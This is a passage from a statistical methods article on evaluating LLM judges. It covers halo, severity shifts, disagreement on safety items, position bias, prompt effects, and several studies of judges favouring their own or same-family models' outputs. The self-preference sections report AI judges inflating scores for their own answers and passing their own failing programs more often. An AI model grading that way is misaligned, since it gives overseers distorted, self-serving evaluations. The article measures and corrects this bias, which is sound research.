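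Sunkavalli then collected 7,700 more scores so that judges and people could be compared on the same English essays and rubrics, and the result reversed:

| English essay set | Judges, median | Judges, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On either set, no judge showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most. The second comparison is better matched, but Sunkavalli ran it after seeing the first result and regards the question as open. The measure is also unstable, since the same human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 when fitted alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when fitted together with the judges.

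A team that needs separate sub-scores can reduce halo by asking for each competency in its own call, which cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 across six of the cheaper judges.

### Does the shift depend on the answer?

Many-facet models usually assume that a rater's severity is the same for everything they grade. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls this assumption potentially unrealistic. A first way to check it is to sort the answers by quality and compute the judge's average difference from the reference score in each band. On Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth.

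Regression to the mean partly explains that pattern. The essays with the highest human scores include some whose marker was unusually generous, so even a perfect judge would tend to score them lower. The reverse happens with the lowest-scored essays.

A fairer check uses two independent human raters. Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by the first rater's score and measured the judges against the second rater, whose errors did not affect the grouping. In two of the four sets, all 11 judges became stricter as quality rose. A third set showed no such trend, and in the fourth, made up of long narratives, judges tended to become more lenient. A single correction would work for only some of these sets.

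The same check works for any feature of the answers. Sachdeva and Boudol added a separate severity adjustment for each combination of judge and the group a comment targeted, and 82 of the 126 adjustments differed significantly from zero. All nine judges flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. Subtracting each judge's average severity would not remove these differences.

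### AI judges and human raters in a smaller study

Song and colleagues compared AI judges with people on essays for a Chinese language exam and found that the AI judges varied less in average strictness. The essays came from 30 students, who each wrote two stories and two email replies. Two experienced raters and seven AI judges gave each essay an overall score from 0 to 6. The variances involving the rater were:

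| Component | Stories, human | Stories, AI | Emails, human | Emails, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Student × rater | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Task × rater | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.188 |
| Student × task × rater, with residual | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

The first row shows that AI judges vary less in strictness than human raters. Their interactions are larger, except student × rater for emails. Song and colleagues projected that using two tasks of each type and two raters would give a reliability of 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI judges.

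Despite the zero for emails, the AI judges differed in strictness on each email task. One gave the highest average on the first task (4.24) and tied for the lowest on the second (3.07). The model counts such shifts as task × rater variance. Averaged over both tasks, the seven judges still ranged from 2.99 to 3.66, but with only two tasks, shifts of this size are enough to explain the whole range.

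If we average each rater's scores over all four tasks, these averages vary about equally within the two groups, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points among the AI judges and 0.30 between the two people.

The human figures are also very uncertain because they rest on one pair of raters. A variance of 0.091 is a standard deviation of 0.30 points on a six-point scale, and the 95% interval for that standard deviation is 0.13 to 9.6 points, calculated as in the earlier table for small panels. The finding also does not hold for all the sub-scores. Task completion, delivery and language use were each scored on two types of task, and the AI judges varied more in strictness than the human raters in four of these six cases.

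| | Sunkavalli | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 2,377 | 120 |
| AI judges | 12 (11 in English) | 7 |
| Human scores | One per Portuguese essay, two per English essay | Two per essay |
| Instructions for the AI judges | Rubric | Rubric, marking rules and scored examples |
| Gap between the two human raters | 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale (English) | 7% of the scale |
| Gap between the most lenient and strictest AI judge | 22% of the scale (Portuguese), 15% to 33% (English) | 12% of the scale |

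The largest contrast is between the human raters. Sunkavalli's English raters had nearly identical averages, while one of the Chinese raters scored higher than the other on all four tasks, by 0.42 points on average. AI judges look erratic compared with the English raters but ordinary compared with the Chinese raters.

How the AI judges were prepared may explain some of the rest. Song and colleagues gave them sample essays for each score level and rules such as giving a 3 to a story that covers only three of the four pictures. This could bring the judges' standards closer together. But neither study compared judges with and without examples, and the studies differ in language, scale and models, so the effect of the examples is unknown.

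### Disagreement about particular items

In Messing's safety experiment, the judges differed little in overall severity and disagreed mainly about particular responses. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 141 items as safe or unsafe, using five prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats, for a total of 50,760 calls. Judge × item disagreement made up 43.9% of the total variance (and a larger share on the logit scale). Wording and temperature contributed less than 5% each.

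The judges unanimously rated most items safe. They disagreed on a few borderline cases, over whether a refusal was adequate. The eight repeats show that this disagreement was more than random variation.

One possible explanation is that the weaker judges were making mistakes that stronger ones would avoid. To test this, Messing had three sets of judges classify the same 24 items, with three wordings, three temperatures and five repeats:

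| Component | Original mixed set | Three frontier judges | Three open-weight judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge × item | 23.8% | 60.6% | 28.3% |
| Judge | 0.1% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Item, within hazard category | 49.8% | 17.2% | 46.9% |
| Residual | 17.8% | 8.5% | 23.5% |

The frontier judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Their share of judge × item disagreement was the highest of the three, and Messing concludes that differences in capability don't explain the disagreement.

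The result shows that using only strong judges does not necessarily remove the disagreement, but the exact percentages could easily change. The original three judges' share was 43.9% in the main experiment but 23.8% here, mostly or entirely because this experiment used fewer items and conditions. With 24 items, a few borderline cases can change the shares a lot. A share can also rise because other components shrink, as the item component did for the frontier judges.

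The experiment provides less information about how the evaluated models compare. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that Messing's analysis treats the item as the thing being measured, so it assesses the quality of labels. Judges could disagree about many individual responses and still agree on which model is safest.

### What to do about each pattern

A uniform shift can be subtracted. Sunkavalli's variance components show how much this would help when two judges, picked at random from a population like these 12, score the same essays. The figures are the typical difference between the judges' scores, as a standard deviation in points:

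| | One essay | Average of 100 essays |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as given, one call each | 139 | 91 |
| After subtracting each judge's severity | 106 | 13 |
| After also averaging many repeat calls | 86 | 11 |

Subtracting each judge's offset removes most of the difference between judges' averages but less than a quarter of the difference between their scores on a single essay. Sunkavalli's own trial of calibration also removed the offset but left much of the disagreement about individual essays. A team reporting a benchmark average may therefore need only the subtraction, while a team deciding whether each student passes also needs to deal with the disagreement about individual essays.

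The rubric is the easiest place to start. The evaluator subtracts each judge's severity, lists the items on which the judges still differ most, and reads them. If many involve the same question, such as what counts as an adequate refusal, the evaluator should add the answer to the rubric. Sachdeva and Boudol's examples suggest a similar problem, since the judges interpreted the most severe questions more literally than people did.

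Because wording had so little effect, Messing concludes that work on prompts is not the priority. But Messing only paraphrased the instructions, whereas a rubric that settles a disputed case changes their meaning.

Adding judges helps when the remaining disagreement comes from errors particular to each judge. In Sunkavalli's data, the judge × essay error for one essay has a standard deviation of 59 points with one judge, 34 with the average of three and 26 with the average of five. In Messing's safety data, using one judge instead of three would raise the variance of the overall safe rate by 106%, while doubling the number of items would cut it by 38.7%.

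Adding AI judges to a human rater does not always improve reliability. For the email tasks, Song and colleagues projected that one person and two AI judges would be less reliable than one person and one AI judge, because a plain average gives the two AI judges together twice the person's weight. That combination was still more reliable than three AI judges.

Human review is the most expensive remedy, so it makes sense to reserve it for items on which judges disagree. Messing tested how informative this disagreement is, using 50 responses about state institutions that nine people had also classified. Items whose verdicts varied more across 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature had lower accuracy against the human majority (a correlation of −0.68). This correlation is partly arithmetic, because verdicts split evenly between two options can be right only half the time, but it is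 useful to know that unanimous verdicts were mostly correct.

In Estonia's upper-secondary essay exam, a third person reviews an essay when the first two human raters' scores differ by more than 30%. According to Karjus and colleagues, this happened for 5.5% of essays in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. A team using AI judges should adjust each judge's scores for its severity before applying such a rule. Otherwise, pairing a strict judge with a lenient one will send many essays to review just because the two judges differ by their usual amount.

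The rule will still miss cases that are hard for people but not for AI judges. Cong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.145 between the misfit in human ratings and the misfit in AI ratings across 6,400 combinations of news summary and criterion. The correlation stayed weak when they compared only the expert raters with the larger judges, although those two groups agreed much better on the quality of the summaries. A random sample of the items on which the judges agree should therefore also go to human reviewers.

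## Finding favouritism toward particular evaluated models

A judge may give its own answers the highest scores because they are the best. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but bias may not fully explain this, because the other seven judges also put its answers first or second most of the time, at an average rank of 2.0.

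Self-preference is the credit a judge gives its own answers beyond what their quality explains. Family preference is the same excess credit given to answers from other models in the judge's family. Both are interactions between judge and evaluated model, but such interactions can have other causes, so most of the analysis consists of ruling those out.

### Holding the answers fixed

Awuni and colleagues found that the usual measure of a family's favouritism mostly reflects the quality of that family's answers. They collected answers to 194 prompts from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers to each prompt in both orders, which made 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the study measures only family preference.

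In each comparison the winner gets one point, or both answers get half a point for a tie. A family's support from a judge is its average over all these comparisons:

support = 0.5 + quality + interaction

The quality terms of the four families sum to zero, and the interactions sum to zero within each judge and within each family. The equation needs no severity term because every comparison awards exactly one point in total, so every judge averages 0.5.

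The usual measure takes a judge's support for its own family and subtracts its average support for the other three. Since the quality terms sum to zero, the other three families' average quality is minus a third of the judge's own family's. The same holds for the interactions, so

usual measure = 4/3 × (quality + interaction)

The corrected measure starts from the same number but subtracts the support that the other three judges give to the same family. Quality is now identical on both sides and cancels:

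corrected measure = 4/3 × interaction

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Usual measure | Part due to quality | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.7 | +2.3 | +3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +8.4 | +7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.8 | −2.6 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | −8.0 | +7.6 |

The last three columns are in percentage points, and small differences are due to rounding. Qwen and Yi have the same corrected value, although Qwen looks heavily biased on the usual measure and Yi looks fair. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and the usual measure has a correlation of 0.95 with estimated ability, compared with −0.24 for the corrected measure.

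The corrected values average 6.7 points, and all four differ significantly from zero. Their size is less certain than their direction. Leaving out Qwen as a judge lowers the average to 3.7 points, and 72 other versions of the analysis gave values from 3.9 to 23.1.

Holding the answers fixed doesn't show which judge is right, because a Gemma judge could be better than the others at recognising what is good in Gemma's answers. To check this, Awuni and colleagues had researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. When they added the human verdicts to a regression, the same-family coefficient rose from 0.370 to 0.382 logits, but it should have fallen if the judges were rewarding quality that people also recognised. The check is fairly weak, though, because the two researchers whose labels they kept agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs, and adjusting for noisy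 labels can't remove much of a real quality difference.

### Verdicts that reverse with answer order

In 55.4% of the comparisons, the judge picked a different winner when the two answers swapped places. Some of these reversals are ordinary noise. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma reversed on 78.8% of pairs and Yi on 53.4%, so noise of this kind can't fully explain either rate.

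Suppose instead that a judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q. The verdicts then conflict with probability q² + (1 − q)², and Gemma's rate implies that q is about 0.88. Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) are below the 50% limit, so their reversals could come from noise, position or both.

Averaging the judge's verdicts over the two orders cancels a preference for the first position. But if the judge picks a different winner when the order is swapped, the pair counts as a tie, which also erases any family preference on that pair. Among pairs where the judge chose the same winner both times, the average lift was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. This suggests that inconsistent judging can hide a good deal of favouritism, but 21.1 isn't a better estimate, because the consistent pairs are a selected group and Qwen contributed far more of them than Gemma.

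A strong position effect can also be mistaken for favouritism. A Gemma-only panel disagreed with the balanced four-family panel on 58.3% of comparisons, and Awuni and colleagues attribute this disagreement mainly to position.

### Random slopes

A crossed model can estimate self-preference directly if it has a term for the cells in which a judge grades its own output. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with a task that removes writing style. Ten LLMs each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. Each LLM then scored all 300 selections three times on a scale of 1 to 7, without knowing which LLM had made them, for a total of 9,000 runs.

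In the raw averages, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher than the rest. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at +1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the most negative gap, at −0.90 points.

Chae and colleagues then fitted a model with a random intercept for each judge, each selecting model and each selection. These intercepts let the general level of scores differ by judge, selecting model and selection, so they account for the judges' severity and the quality of the selecting models and selections. The self-preference coefficient was +0.181 points, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.23.

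This model assumes that the self effect is the same for all ten judges. A random slope drops that assumption by giving each judge its own self effect, drawn from a normal distribution. In lme4, with `self` equal to 1 when the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, a basic version for the invented team would be:

```
score ~ self + (1 | judge) + (0 + self | judge) +
  (1 | evaluated) + (1 | item) + (1 | evaluated:item)
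```

The second judge term is the random slope, which lets the self effect vary between judges. When Chae and colleagues added one, the estimate stayed at +0.181, but the interval widened to −0.08 to 0.44. The intercept-only model had assumed that all judges shared one self effect, and it used all 900 self-scores to estimate it. With random slopes, the average self effect is estimated from only ten judges, whose effects had an estimated standard deviation of 0.41. The standard error is then about 0.41/√10 = 0.13, which accounts for nearly all of the new interval's width. If self effects are normally distributed, about a third of similar judges would score their own selections too low.

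The other change dropped two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, that barely told the selections apart. Each had placed at least 81% of its ratings on two adjacent scores. Without them, the intercept-only estimate fell to +0.003, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.06. Flat scores look generous to weak answers, as with Qwen on MT-Bench. If the other judges rated these two models' selections below average, an additive model would count the flat scores as self-preference, even though the two judges' raw self gaps were close to zero (+0.04 and −0.08).

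The result from dropping the two judges is therefore stronger evidence than the random-slope result. The random-slope result shows only that ten judges are too few to estimate the average self-preference precisely, since its interval still includes 0.4 points.

Statisticians disagree about how many random slopes to include. Based on simulations, Barr and colleagues recommended including every slope the design allows, because omitting one can produce false positives. However, the data may not support this "maximal" model. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) counts 90 parameters for a maximal model with three factors and reports that even small models often fail to converge. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015) points out that the number of correlations between slopes grows quickly, and argues that maximal models are not needed to prevent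 false positives. In simulations, *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) found that the maximal model is too conservative when the true slopes vary little, so it misses real effects.

A common compromise is to start with a large model and then simplify it. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, which studied how people and four AI judges choose between answers to scientific questions. Their starting model gave each of three groupings an intercept and five slopes, which takes 3 × 21 = 63 variances and correlations. They then removed terms one at a time, using a criterion that penalises complexity.

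The dispute matters less for self-preference, because the formula above adds only one variance, that of the effect being tested. In the data from Chae and colleagues, the standard deviation of that effect was more than twice its average, so there is little reason to leave that variance out.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Chae and colleagues also tested whether a label alone changes the score. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally when blind to their source. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge then scored every selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. With three repeats, this took 4,800 runs.

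Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's. The actual source changed scores by only 0.02 points, and the label had the same effect whether it was true or false. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label.

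The effect also appeared with full research proposals, where the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.196 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.116.

Model names had a different effect on the medical questions. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 rank positions. A name such as "gpt-5.6-sol" doesn't tell a judge that the answer is its own, and it adds the influence of the model's reputation. An evaluator should therefore remove both model names and phrases such as "your previous answer", although most of the self-preference that Ansari and colleagues measured was present without any label.

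### Adjusting for human ratings

When human scores are available, a regression can compare a judge's treatment of its own answers with its treatment of equally good answers from other models. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used this equation:

judge's score = baseline + judge's severity + (judge's slope × human score) + self-bias + family bias + quality dimension

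The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term only to answers from other models in its family. The slope allows for differences in how judges use the scale, and is small for a judge that bunches its scores. In one simulated example, a judge has a slope of 0.8 and a self-bias of 0.25. When people rate two answers at 0.5, this judge gives 0.40 to the one from another model and 0.65 to its own.

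Nine models each answered 596 prompts, giving 5,364 answers. Three trained people rated every answer on up to six dimensions, such as completeness and faithfulness, and the nine models also rated the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially on faithfulness. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

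These biases were small, around 0.02 when most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0. But the models scored so closely that 0.02 was also about the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pattern stayed much the same with an ordered logistic model, with a control for length, and with AI scores in place of human scores.

The weak point is noise in the human ratings. Suppose a judge with no self-bias writes answers that are truly 0.04 better than average, and half the variance in the human ratings (within each model's answers) is noise. The noise halves the estimated slope, so the regression explains only 0.02 of the advantage and the other 0.02 appears as self-bias, which is as large as the biases in the study. The human raters' average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, partly because most scores were near the top, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that such noise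 can inflate their estimates. Noise could also produce some of Llama 3 8B's negative bias, since its answers were among the weakest, but it is less likely to explain the large negative bias on faithfulness, where the human ratings hardly differed between models.

An evaluator without human scores can include a separate quality term for each evaluated model in the regression. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, did this with 7,489 verdicts and found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family. This method adjusts for the judges' strictness and the models' average quality, but not for differences in how sharply the judges separate good responses from bad.

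### A narrow score range that looks like favouritism

In the earlier MT-Bench table, all five judges have a positive interaction with their own answers, and Qwen's is the largest at +1.15. Zhu and colleagues compare each judge's scores with the panel's average and interpret the same pattern as self-preference. But Qwen's narrow range of scores makes it look generous to weak models, and Qwen is the weakest of the five.

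A regression like that of Spiliopoulou and colleagues can allow for this, with the other judges' averages in place of human scores. For example, GPT gave Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen scores of 8.20, 7.91, 6.90 and 6.09, and the other four judges gave them averages of 8.89, 8.79, 8.11 and 7.39. A straight line fitted to predict GPT's scores from the other judges' averages has a slope of 1.38. The other judges gave GPT's own answers an average of 8.73, and for that average the line predicts a score of 7.88 from GPT. GPT gave itself 8.67, which is 0.79 higher than predicted.

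| Judge | Interaction with its own answers | Slope | Predicted self-score | Actual self-score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +0.61 | 1.38 | 7.88 | 8.67 | +0.79 |
| Qwen | +1.15 | 0.09 | 7.78 | 8.02 | +0.24 |
| Claude | +0.33 | 1.89 | 8.35 | 8.52 | +0.17 |
| Gemini | +0.35 | 1.87 | 9.81 | 9.88 | +0.07 |
| Llama | +0.27 | 0.30 | 8.65 | 8.71 | +0.06 |

Most of Qwen's apparent favouritism disappears, and GPT now shows the most. The raw scores support the result for GPT. All four other judges scored Gemini higher than GPT, by 0.11 to 0.19 points, while GPT scored itself 0.47 points higher than Gemini.

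This calculation is illustrative and provides only weak evidence, because each judge has only four points. The 95% prediction interval for GPT's excess runs from about 0.2 to 1.4 points, and the other four intervals include zero. Even GPT's excess would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing five judges. Qwen's excess depends on extrapolating its line, because the other judges scored Qwen's answers well below those of any other model. The other judges' averages also include their own self-scores, and Gemini's self-score is so close to 10 that there was little room for an excess.

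The same calculation gives different results on MindEval, the mental-health benchmark from the same study, so a judge's self-preference on one benchmark is a poor guide to its self-preference on another. Claude has by far the largest excess, 1.12 on a five-point scale, while GPT's is only 0.14. Qwen's self-score is 0.78 above the panel's average but 0.43 below the predicted score, though this prediction is again an extrapolation.

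### Length and other measured features

Some judge × model interactions arise because judges differ in how much they reward a feature of the answers, such as length. Suppose Judge A adds 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, Judge B ignores length, and Model X writes 150 words more than Model Y. Judge A's scores will favour X by 0.3 points more than Judge B's, even if Judge A would treat any other wordy model the same way. The analyst can test this by measuring each answer's length and adding a random slope for it, `(0 + length | judge)`. If the judge × model variance then shrinks, length accounts for part of it.

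Hou and colleagues found that judges differed greatly in how they responded to citations and length. When one answer had more citations than the other by one standard deviation, Skywork-Critic-70B was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose it. Llama 3.3 70B was 2.1 points less likely to, and citations had no significant effect on Gemma or Qwen. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, while Skywork hardly responded to length. A model that cites heavily would therefore do badly with Skywork for reasons unrelated to its family.

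A feature that all judges reward equally can't explain an interaction, however strong its effect. Among the medical answers, doubling the length improved an answer's rank by 1.31 places. Yet models showed less self-preference when their answers were longer, although they showed more self-preference for longer answers in a second experiment with simulated consultations. Length also didn't explain the family preference found by Awuni and colleagues. Their same-family coefficient rose slightly, from 0.270 to 0.301, as they added controls for quality, style, length and other features.

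Only one feature, how predictable the text was to the judge, lowered the coefficient. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and text whose tokens have high probabilities is text the model might have written itself. Awuni and colleagues computed these probabilities for the first 400 characters of every answer. On average, a token in an answer from the judge's own family was about twice as probable as one in an answer from another family. Including this difference in the regression reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which was still significant.

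Awuni and colleagues reject the conclusion that familiarity causes 61% of the favouritism. Models trained on similar data may write alike and also score answers by similar standards. Predictable text would then tend to score highly even if predictability itself had no effect. Predictability may also be partly a sign of quality, since a clear and correct answer is often easier to predict than a muddled one.

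The family coefficient in a logistic regression can also change when the analyst adds a variable unrelated to family. Suppose half the comparisons start at −2 logits and half at +2, and belonging to the judge's family always adds 1 logit. The average chance of winning rises from 50% to 61%, an increase of only 0.45 logits. A regression that ignores the two kinds of comparison will estimate the family effect at about 0.45, and one that includes them will estimate it at 1, but this difference is not evidence about what causes the effect.

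To test whether familiarity affects a judge's scores, a researcher would have to rewrite answers to be more or less predictable to the judge without changing their quality. Until someone runs that test, predictability is useful as a warning sign. If one model's answers are much more predictable to the judge than the rest, the judge's scores for that model deserve a closer look.

### Is self-preference real?

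The best case against it comes from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026). Earlier studies counted how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer over a better one. But a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to grade answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and compared the two voting rates.

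On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% of its vote, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the older method remained after this control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On news summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior summaries.

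Some self-preference remained on MMLU, where all five Qwen2.5 models favoured their own wrong answers, by 2.8 points for the smallest model and 19.3 for the largest. The largest had only 50 wrong answers to test, but the bias rose steadily with model size, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The control also leaves out an error that matters to evaluators, which arises when a judge is more lenient towards wrong answers to questions it can't solve. Suppose a judge passes 10% of wrong answers to questions it can solve and 50% of wrong answers to questions it can't, whoever wrote them. All of its own wrong answers are to questions it can't solve, so it passes half of them. If another model's wrong answers are split evenly between the two kinds of question, the judge passes 30% of them. When each model is wrong 20% of the time, the judge inflates its own pass rate by 10 points and the other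 model's by 6. Roytburg and colleagues would rightly find no self-preference, but the leaderboard would still have a four-point error in the judge's favour.

This may explain part of the results in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). The judges decided whether programs would pass particular tests, and their verdicts were checked by running the programs. Eight of the twelve judges wrongly passed failed tests at a significantly higher rate for their own programs than for those of unrelated models. GPT-5's rate was 20 times as high for its own programs, but this is a ratio between small numbers, since its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. A model that overlooked a special case when writing a program may well overlook it again when grading. When the task was to follow simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, eleven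 of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

The strongest recent evidence for self-preference is the medical study. Because Ansari and colleagues compare ranks given to the same answer, neither severity nor a narrow score range can produce the effect. The average ranks below follow from the reported win rates and differences, and 1 is the best rank:

| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other judges | Difference | Difference in score (0–5) |
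|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight differences in rank are positive, and they average 1.22 positions. The scores alone would have been misleading, because GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them more than two positions higher. This suggests that it is a severe judge and scored the competing answers even lower.

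Ranks can also mislead, because a judge that ranks partly at random will move every answer toward the middle, which helps weak models. This could explain the small differences for the two Qwen judges. It could not explain the difference for Claude Opus 5, whose answers would have moved down from the top, or for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers the other judges already placed near the middle.

The doctors' review is incomplete, so the study can't yet rule out that the judges graded their own answers correctly. It seems unlikely that all eight did so while the other seven judges were wrong each time, but a model may reward the kinds of evidence and detail it includes in its own answers, and doctors might agree with some of those choices.

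Self-preference therefore seems real for some judges on some tasks, but much smaller than the early studies suggested. The evidence is strongest for written answers. When Chae and colleagues removed the writing, they found no clear preference in blind scores of story selections, even though a simple classifier could identify, about half the time, which of the ten models had made a selection. This is consistent with judges responding to familiar text, but story selections differ from medical answers in many other ways.

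Self-preference varies too much between judges for one correction to fit them all. In the medical study, it ranged from 0.3 to 2.9 positions, and Llama 3 8B and several judges in the story task marked their own work down. A team whose judge is also an evaluated model, or is related to one, needs to measure the effect on its own items. To do this, it needs judges from other model families to score the same answers, and a known correct answer for at least some items.

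## Finding the effects of prompt wording, rating scale and task domain

A change of prompt template can interact strongly with the judge and still have no main effect, as in this invented example:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7.0 | 6.4 | −0.6 |
| Judge B | 6.5 | 7.1 | +0.6 |
| Average | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.0 |

A team that uses only Judge A would see its scores fall by 0.6 points after switching templates, even though the bottom row shows no difference between the templates. The switch also changes which judge is stricter.

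To test for both effects, an evaluator has every judge score the same answers under both templates and calculates each judge's change. The average change estimates the main effect. If the changes vary between judges by more than random noise would explain, there is an interaction. The same test works for rating scales, once the evaluator has converted all scores to a common range. For several factors at once, the lme4 formula is:

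```
score ~ template + scale + domain + (1 | judge) +
  (1 | judge:template) + (1 | judge:scale) + (1 | judge:domain) + ...
```

The dots stand for the item and evaluated-model terms from the earlier formula. Leaving out the interactions with judge makes the estimates of the main effects look more precise than they are, just as leaving out the random slope did for self-preference.

In Messing's safety data, prompt wording explained little of the variance of a single verdict. With five wordings and three judges, its main effect also contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the overall safe rate, but the interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4%. With only one wording and one judge, Messing's formula makes the interaction's contribution 15 times as large, which is roughly 45% of the new total variance.

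### A comparison of 180 judge designs

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges on two kinds of task. In the rating task, the judges rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others. Each judge used three prompts and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), for a total of 120 designs across the ten judges. Between 10 and 15 people also rated each sentence from 1 to 7.

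In the classification task, the judges decided whether each of 600 answers to difficult exam questions was correct, with the reference answer in view. Three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort made 60 designs.

The base prompt contained little more than the instruction and the output format. The short prompt added some guidance and three or four examples. The long prompt added detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

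On the classification task, longer prompts hardly changed accuracy but greatly changed the kind of error. The share of errors in which a judge passed a wrong answer fell from 81.3% with the base prompt to 52.4% with the long one. The published totals imply these counts, out of 12,000 verdicts for each prompt:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Net error in the pass rate |
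|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | +2.1 points |
| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | +1.5 points |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | +0.2 points |

The long prompt prevented 81 lenient errors but added 150 harsh ones, so the judges made more mistakes in total. The pass rate still became almost correct on average because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

The long prompt lowered the pass rate of all ten judges, by only 0.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5 but by 3.9 points for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The average drop was 1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3 across judges. If we treat the ten judges as a sample, the 95% interval for the average drop is about 1.0 to 2.8 points. The prompt therefore has both a main effect and an interaction with the judge. Reasoning effort had no detectable effect on accuracy or on the kind of error.

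Some of the harsh errors may not be mistakes. Under the long prompt, judges must check the reasoning as well as the final answer and fail any response that contains a critical error. A judge that follows this rule will fail a correct answer with faulty reasoning, which a judge with the base prompt might pass. The study's answer key also affects which verdicts count as errors, though not the changes in pass rate. For 553 of the 600 items, the key is the verdict that at least 90% of the judge designs gave, so a mistake that nearly all of them made would count as correct.

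Gemini 3.7 Flash was by far the most lenient judge, and 208 of its 214 errors were lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that something like self-preference may be involved. Because only one model was evaluated, the data can't separate self-preference from general leniency.

### Does the choice of judge matter most?

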